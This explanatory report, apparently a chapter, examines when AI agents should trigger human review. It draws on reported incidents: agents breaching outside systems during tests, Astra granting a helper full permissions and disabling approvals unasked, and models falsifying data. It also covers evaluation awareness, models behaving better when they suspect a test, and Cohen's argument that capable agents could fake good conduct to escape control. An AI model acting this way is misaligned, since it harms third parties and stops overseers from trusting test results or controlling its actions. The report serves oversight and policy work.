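METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so the dates on which OpenAI noticed each sign come from OpenAI's own account.

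Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In the clearest example, somebody saw a suspicious property of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had the measurement that a complete trigger needs, but no effective rule about who had to review it.

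OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of agents in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it learned from the incident.

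OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

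Random checks would probably not have found these incidents. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic found them by searching for a specific sign, access to the internet. It had told the models they had no access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A simple configuration trigger could have tested the connection before each run. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped.

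The first search also missed a set of test transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. An audit can only find problems in the records it covers, so a company should compare its list of records with an independent source, such as its bills for computing time.

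Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. This process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is consistent with a catch rate as low as about 47%, at 95% confidence. It is even weaker evidence if Anthropic designed the scan with those cases in mind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR will investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

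A trigger that covers only "deployment" would exempt runs like these if the company relied on its own label for them. Basing the rule on what the agent can reach is safer. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that Anthropic now uses software that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to leave a test environment, and can block the action and alert a person.

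OpenAI now requires monitoring of the agent's reasoning in all tests and training with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, which might have made a difference in May. The rule still relies on someone answering the alarm, but OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alarms to shut the activity down automatically.

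## What if the agent can tell that it is being tested?

In most of the failures described so far, measuring the agent did not change how it behaved. If the invoice company has tested only short jobs, it can test long ones as well and calculate a more accurate catch rate. This remedy fails if the agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because the added jobs are also tests.

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Suppose the company gives its agent 1,000 made-up invoices to find out how often it pays without checking the supplier's account. If the agent is more careful when an invoice looks made up, the result may reveal little about how often it skips the check on real invoices.

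### How recognition biases a result

Let a be the share of tests that the agent recognises, q₁ the rate of the behaviour when it suspects a test, and q₂ the rate when it doesn't. The company then measures

measured rate = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₂

Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the tests and always checks the account in those, but otherwise skips the check 1% of the time. The skip rate measured in testing is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%. If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its skip rate in real work is 1%, five times the measured rate. A trigger that requires review above 0.5% would not fire, although the real rate is twice that threshold.

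The company observes only the 0.2% rate. If it assumes q₁ is 0, it can calculate q₂ by dividing the measured rate by 1 − a, but it may not know a either.

| Share of tests recognised | Real rate that would produce a measured 0.2% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 4% |

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the agent can recognise tests. After 1,000 tests without an incident, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the incident rate at about 0.3%. If the agent recognises a fraction a of the tests, only the rest are informative, and the limit rises to 3/((1 − a)n). If it recognises 80%, about 200 informative tests remain and the limit is 1.5%. If it recognises every test, clean results set no limit.

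An agent can also mistake real work for a test. If it does so in a share b of real jobs, the real rate is b·q₁ + (1 − b)·q₂, and the error in the test is

measured rate − real rate = (a − b)(q₁ − q₂)

The test is therefore accurate if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. If the agent suspects a test more often during tests than during real work, the result is too low when suspicion makes it behave better and too high when suspicion makes it behave worse. A study of how often models recognise tests provides evidence about a, but establishing the size or direction of the error also requires evidence about q₁ and q₂.

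### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from deployment. The full set contained 413 test and 333 deployment transcripts. Each model's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of three commercial families scored highest in its family.

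These scores are not values of a, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly. They treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This limit assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and changing which model produced the deployment transcripts could change the rankings.

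Other studies count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tracked this during an experimental training run, and Li and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent figures from Apollo's six simulated environments for detecting deception and sabotage, and from a simulation that OpenAI built from its employees' past coding tasks.

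| Model | Where researchers measured it | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental OpenAI model | During training | Rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | During training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's environments, very high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments, very high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments, maximum effort | 50.6% |
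| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation from past coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation from past coding tasks | 9.6% |

Astra's rate is four to five times as high in Apollo's environments as in OpenAI's simulation, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. A company therefore cannot assume that the rate in a developer's report applies to its own tests with made-up invoices.

Models also sometimes recognize a test without saying so in their written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put its awareness into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used linear probes to compare six open models' activations with what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness. Yet in every model, a probe could separate test questions from ordinary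 chats with a score above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues use. The correlation between the probe's score for a question and the awareness expressed in the answer never exceeded 0.19.

The probes may have picked up differences in style between test questions and chats, so their results don't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested. Still, a developer should not treat the absence of any mention of testing in the written reasoning as evidence that a is zero. Even the direction of change from one model to the next can be unclear. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Anthropic's automated audits pointed the other way.

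### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct way to measure the effect of recognising a test is to keep the task the same and change only whether the model believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions stated that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one environment, and its author calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test when the instructions didn't mention one, in which case the true effect is larger.

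*AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a larger experiment in which ten models were told that their answers either might or would not be monitored. The models answered two-option questions about everyday dilemmas, choosing between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told of possible monitoring, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The models with the largest increases often mentioned the prospect of retraining. The experiment did not test agents at work, and the models were told about monitoring instead of having to notice it.

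*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests for scheming in which a model's explicit recognition, in its reasoning, that it was being tested could reduce its covert actions, and removing such reasoning could increase them.

Other studies find that recognising a test has little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only 5 of 25 models changed their compliance by more than 1%, and another in which stated awareness had limited influence on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which detecting a test, changing behaviour and being easy to control were only weakly related. A model that recognises most tests may therefore behave the same way in those as in the tests it doesn't recognise.

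Recognising that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex use. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in the records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

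Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to what the models thought the test measured. Those that correctly guessed it measured respect for warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it measured resistance to planted instructions. The latter presumably took the warning itself for a planted instruction. The comparison covers only six models and roughly matched situations, but it shows that a trigger based on test results can raise false alarms as well as miss real problems.

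AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

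If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are simulated, the 12% rate overstates the danger to real systems. But an agent that attacks whenever it believes the targets are simulated will do real damage each time it is wrong. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their limits. In the formula, those cases belong to b, and a high q₁ makes them dangerous.

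Developers have begun to report whether a model recognises a test separately from how that recognition affects its behaviour. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Another model judges this from the written reasoning, so the judgement does not establish what caused the behaviour. Anthropic instead looks for internal signs of awareness that are connected to a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper objects that Anthropic does not report whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the audit's results for it.

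### An argument against relying on tests

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that some future agents cannot be tested for safety at all. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which it defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving desired results.

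Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent that maximises its reward over a long period has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward or switching the agent off.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could succeed.
3. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would be dangerous, because it might take it.
4. A fake opportunity works only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until someone deploys it.

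In the formula, a approaches 1 and q₁ is 0, so the measured rate is close to 0 whatever q₂ is. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. The rule applies before the agent exists, so it does not depend on how the agent behaves.

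The first step assumes that the agent will consider interfering with its own reward and will do so if it benefits. This may not be true of current models. Cohen himself described the language models of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came mainly from imitating human text. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he does not expect them to pursue goals much more competently than people do. Developers have since used more reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that this training alone led one OpenAI model to reason about how it would be graded. This makes current agents more like the ones Cohen describes, but it does not show that they value reward above everything else.

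The fourth step doesn't describe current models well either. They recognise many tests, but AISI still saw Astra misbehave, and Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved worse in a test than in real use. Cohen anticipates this objection, arguing that tests based on deception will probably work for years until an agent sees through one, and that their earlier success would be no evidence about that agent. This is logically sound, but it means that no result from today's models could refute the argument. The steady rise in test recognition supports part of the argument, but the claim about what a far more capable agent would do rests on reasoning about incentives.

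The argument is much stronger for catastrophic harms than for everyday ones, because its third step depends on the size of the harm. A company cannot risk even one real attempt to take over its infrastructure. But it can tolerate a few wrong payments, so it can let the invoice agent make real payments of up to $50 and check each one, without having to convince the agent that a fake task is real.

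### Identifying the agents to prohibit

A regulator that adopted this rule would need to decide which agents are too capable. A test of an agent's abilities might fail for the same reason as a test of its conduct, since the agent could deliberately perform below its best. In the interview, Cohen proposes listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating the resources and type of training needed to produce them. He suggests training compute as one possible measure, though he calls it rough and crude. He mentions powers of ten with exponents from the twenties to the thirties but does not settle on a cut-off.

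A proposal based on how an agent plans thus falls back partly on a compute threshold, although Osogami sees a weakness in such thresholds for agents that rely on inference. The threshold still helps here because an agent cannot change how much compute went into its training by behaving well in a test. The type of training has the same advantage and is closer to the property that worries Cohen. An inspector with access to the training records could check whether the developer rewarded results over hours or over months.

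The boundary would also include some harmless agents, and Cohen accepts this until researchers can draw a better boundary. He describes one design that might be exempt, an agent in a sealed room that pursues only reward received before the door opens. Such an agent would have no reason to affect the outside world, but it would be inconvenient for much ordinary business.

### More realistic tests

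Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI warns that they have to keep doing this, because an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae reports that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations as tests if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

OpenAI based its simulation for Astra on 54,218 coding tasks that employees had previously given to its models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra produce that turn again, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge shown an original run and Astra's simulated one mistook the simulated run for the original 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant that the judge could not tell them apart.

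Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and every suspicion appeared in its reasoning, the measured rate of serious misbehaviour would be only about 9% too low. OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in tasks where neither model mentioned a test.

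Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's improvement over Sol. Unstated awareness might explain some of it. The flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing than that of earlier models. Past tasks are also poor for finding very rare harms, or harms in work that no earlier model could do.

For the invoice company, the shadow trial is a better version of the same idea. The agent receives the same live invoices it would handle in deployment, so a and b should be almost equal and the error close to zero, but only as long as nothing in the trial reveals that the agent's payments never go out.

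OpenAI also uses agents with large computing budgets to search for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records. Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, which may be enough to trigger a review, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

### Reading and changing activations

A developer that can read a model's activations may be able to detect that the model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. The developer can also try to measure q₂ by weakening the model's internal signal that it is being tested and rerunning the same tasks. If the rate of harmful actions rose from 0.2% to 1%, the original result would have been far too reassuring. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing such signals altered safety-related behaviour.

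Heidari and colleagues' results show that this is hard to do reliably. Strengthening the signal in four models made them mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Weakening it did not consistently reduce these mentions, partly because the models rarely mentioned tests to begin with. Strong changes could also damage a model's performance, and one model returned empty answers. A developer would have to show that a change in behaviour came from the model's belief about the test and not from such damage.

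### Triggers that conduct in a test cannot alter

A trigger based on an agent's permissions, inputs or memory gives the same result whether or not the agent recognises a test, because these facts come from its set-up. This is the main advantage of configuration triggers for agents whose test results are in doubt. For example, an agent whose login opens the payment system has that access however well it behaves in tests. These triggers show that an agent could misuse a permission, but not how likely it is to do so.

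An agent may still be able to change its set-up during real work. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to create an hourly helper that would fix failing code. Without asking, Astra gave the helper permission to take every available action across its connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. This is another reason to prevent an agent from changing its own settings. A company should also avoid relaxing a configuration trigger based on doubtful test results, for instance by raising the payment limit to $5,000 after a month of perfect scores on made-up invoices.

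An agent's suspicion that it is being observed distorts a measurement only when people use its behaviour under observation to predict how it behaves when it is not observed. Triggers that operate on real work avoid this problem. If the agent behaves better because it expects the payment software to check the account on every payment, the company benefits, as long as the software does check every one.

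Test results can still provide some evidence, especially when differences between models are large. In one of Apollo's environments, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra's underlying rate were also 36% and it behaved well only when it recognised the test, it would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the runs. Across Apollo's tests, its reasoning revealed recognition only 50.6% of the time, although it may have recognised other tests without saying so. Apollo is more cautious and does not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the model's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another leading model for a similar reason.

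A company can build the same caution into a trigger by requiring testers to report, with every result, an estimate of a, the share of tests the agent recognised. The company then divides the measured rate by 1 − a before comparing it with the cut-off. With a measured rate of 0.2% and a cut-off of 0.5%, the trigger would fire once a exceeded 60%. If nobody can estimate a, the company should treat the result as missing, and a clerk should keep approving the payments.

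## What do laws and company rules trigger on today?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American state laws would require the invoice company to have a clerk approve every payment, though it could choose to. Legislators have tied most duties to the size of a model's training run or the job a system is meant to do. Some rules do mention autonomy, tools and behaviour, but they usually leave someone to judge what level should trigger a duty.

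### Training compute and the EU's other criteria

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as amended up to July 2026, gives two routes into this class. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can change the compute cut-off as hardware and algorithms improve.

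On the first route, the developer measures its own model and must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the cut-off or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The second route relies on a list of criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the text, begins the list with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions others, including the number of business and end users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it, but this settles only one criterion. Autonomy and tools have no such cut-off, so the Commission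 has to weigh them case by case.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says autonomy and tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission designates a model, but gives no example of a model designated on those grounds. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Compute is the criterion with the clearest practical effect, because the presumption based on it applies automatically. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

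Even a designation based on autonomy would apply to the model, so the invoice company could still let its agent pay suppliers without asking anyone.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. As *Regulating AI Agents* describes it, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a model will be used with tools and scaffolding, they must test it with them. They then compare the results with risk tiers linked to capabilities, add a safety margin, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is unacceptable. An agent's configuration therefore affects how developers run the test, but capability is still the main trigger for safeguards.

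### The job an agent is meant to do

Most of the AI Act's duties for complete systems apply only if the system is "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product of certain types, or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as employment or education. This is a property-based trigger in the broad sense, because it depends on the agent's intended use.

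Nannini and colleagues show that agents with the same design can face very different rules. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk and needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties. Another agent on their list reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and triggers payments. Those tasks don't make it high-risk, though assessing people's creditworthiness would. An agent could therefore have access to a company's entire bank balance and still fall outside the Act's strictest rules for systems.

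The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name, decides the intended use, which gives it a reason to describe the agent narrowly. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are meant to prevent this. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

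Customers can also change an agent's status. If the invoice company began using its agent to score credit applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on that role's duties. The original provider would have to give the company technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

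These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", so an agent that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient will not count as one just because the machine is a regulated product.

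### Oversight that matches autonomy

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. This wording sets no trigger for review because it doesn't include a scale of autonomy, a cut-off or a point at which a person must look. A company with an agent that screens job applications could not tell from this sentence whether a recruiter has to approve each rejection or check a sample once a month.

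Nannini and colleagues argue that whether a person must be able to intervene before an action depends on the provider's own risk assessment. If the action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable, checking it afterwards is not enough. They would also let the required oversight vary between decisions. For example, a credit score close to the approval cutoff would need more attention than one far above it.

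To keep approvals from stopping all work, they suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action under review. A recruitment agent waiting for approval to reject one candidate could keep arranging interviews with others. When the approval arrived, the software would recheck the paused steps before running them, in case circumstances had changed.

One part of Article 14 is specific enough to be a complete trigger, because it sets out what prompts a review, when it must happen and who must do it. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt. Applying the rule doesn't require measuring how autonomous the system is.

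*Regulating AI Agents* considers the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that supervision after the event becomes a poor way to manage risk when the AI both makes decisions and carries them out. (Microsoft, which sells AI agents, helped fund their research.) Reed and colleagues add that the company using an agent may not know about risks that the developer or an intermediary created, or that arose only when their products were combined. A rule that makes an agent's user responsible for measuring its properties therefore also needs to give that user access to the information.

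### When does a changed agent need a new assessment?

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when the provider put it on the market. The Act calls a later change a "substantial modification" if

the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, **and** it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Installing a new model or connecting a payment system is a definite event to examine. It is less clear whether gradual changes in an agent's behaviour while it runs count as a modification.

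Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. The examples below are invented and concern an agent that screens job applications.

| Kind of change | Example | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation the provider anticipated | The agent chooses between two documented search tools | Not a substantial modification, if the provider tested and assessed this behaviour |
| Learning after release | The agent updates its model's weights using recruiters' decisions | A candidate for one, if the first assessment did not cover the learning |
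| Unplanned drift | The agent remembers past rejections and begins to mark down applicants from one university | The hardest case, because nobody chose the change and it has no clear date |

The Act takes the concept from general EU product law, where the Commission's non-binding Blue Guide has a three-part test for software. An update makes a product new if all three conditions hold: it changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way that was not anticipated in the original risk assessment, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

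The test was meant for separate updates, such as new software for a machine. In the university example, the second condition is probably met, since unfair rejections have become more likely, but nobody updated or re-released the agent. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current framework and do not think the Act's own definition resolves it.

They do, however, conclude from the Act's other requirements that a provider may not put a high-risk agent on the EU market if it cannot trace how the agent's behaviour drifts, because it then cannot show that the agent still complies. In April 2026 they described this as the current legal position, but under the Omnibus the requirements they rely on will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Their conclusion is also a legal argument, not a court decision, though it would prevent a provider from escaping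 the rule by keeping poor records.

The word "foresee" creates another loophole. A provider could write in its first assessment that the agent may combine any of its tools in any order, and later claim to have foreseen whatever the agent did. An assessor should accept such a description only if the provider has tested a comparable range of behaviour.

Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Like other compute thresholds, this one can miss fine-tuning that uses little compute but changes a model's behaviour a great deal.

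### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies based on compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's figure. A developer of such a model must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test spares smaller companies the extra work, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is.

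SB 53 also has triggers based on incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This behavioural trigger is binding law, but it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer decides whether the risk has risen enough. The law then requires a report, but it does not require anyone to stop the model while the state reads it.

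New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar compute and revenue cut-offs but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both states' laws place duties on the developers of very large models, not on a company deciding whether its invoice agent can make payments.

### Company frameworks

The main safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all trigger on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, which METR considered when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers, among other capabilities, whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", including one for help with high-impact cyberattacks. Each developer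 decides whether its own model has reached the relevant level, sometimes with advice from outside testers.

The same companies use behavioural triggers in their operating rules. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms combines capability and behavioural triggers, because a model's capability determines which runs OpenAI must monitor and the agent's behaviour determines when staff should pause one. Anthropic's coding agent must turn to a person after repeated blocks. These rules apply more directly to an agent's daily work than the frameworks do, but a company can change them as easily as any other product setting.

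### Approval before consequential actions

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to define points at which a human must approve an agent's action. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Users can add their own conditions, such as a maximum purchase price. The framework is voluntary, and organisations set the thresholds themselves.

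It is hard to know how many organisations do anything similar. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for signs of it by checking whether 63 public documents about agents described particular controls clearly, partly or not at all. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

A document counted as clearly describing a checkpoint only if it placed a pause, check or request for approval before a consequential action. A general promise to keep a human in the loop counted as partial unless it specified the timing and the type of action. A document counted as distinguishing actions by risk if it treated them differently according to their type, stakes or uncertainty instead of applying one approval rule to everything.

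| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Differences in risk between actions | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| When the agent hands a matter over | 7 | 43 | 13 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |

Almost half the documents clearly distinguished actions by risk, but fewer than one in ten clearly placed a checkpoint before the consequential ones, so at least 24 documents did the first without the second. For example, a document might class financial actions as high-risk, which identifies a property that should trigger review, but never specify who has to approve those actions or when.

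The right place for a checkpoint depends on the work. Shi and DiFranzo point out that reviewing a coding agent's changes before they become part of the main program is sensible, but comes too late if the agent's tests have already contacted an outside service. An agent filling in web forms should ask before it submits something that is difficult to undo, not before every click. Before an agent books a flight, the person should see the exact itinerary, final price and cancellation terms, because a vague "shall I proceed?" may not give them enough information to judge.

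These counts are uncertain. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by a second coder. If a more generous coder had counted ten of the 40 documents rated partial for checkpoints as clear, the clear total would have risen from 6 to 16. The sample was also not random. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of detail about how agents run, which should have made controls easier to find. But many were research papers about something else, and companies may have controls they do not publish. The review covers only what outsiders can see, so it can't show how many agents stop for approval.

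### The rules side by side

| Rule | Quantity | Cut-off | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute presumption | Training compute | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developer | Notice to the Commission, then testing, security and incident reporting |
| EU AI Act, designation | Autonomy, tools and users, among others | None overall | Commission | The same duties for the model |
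| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use | Use in a listed area or regulated product | Provider | Conformity assessment and human oversight, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Unforeseen change to a high-risk system | Compliance affected or purpose changed | Provider or whoever makes the change | New conformity assessment |
| California SB 53, framework | Training compute and revenue | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million | Developer | Published safety framework |
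| California SB 53, deception | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Materially higher catastrophic risk | Developer | Report within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers | An incident as the law defines it | Developer | Report within 72 hours |
| Singapore's agentic framework (voluntary) | Type of action or unusual behaviour | The organisation decides | Organisation using the agent | Human approval |
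| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks | Dangerous capability | A described level of ability | Developer | Stronger safeguards or limits on release |
| OpenAI's alarm rule | Signs of misconduct in a run | Most severe alarms | Monitoring software and staff | Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

Laws and company rules already use property-based triggers, but the rules with definite numbers mostly measure other things, such as training compute or revenue, which a regulator can compare with a figure in the law. When a rule depends on an agent's autonomy, tools or behaviour, someone has to judge whether there is enough of it to matter, and that person often works for the company with the agent. None of these rules limits how long an agent can run autonomously. Only Singapore's guidance, which is voluntary, would have a person approve the invoice agent's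 payments before the money is sent.
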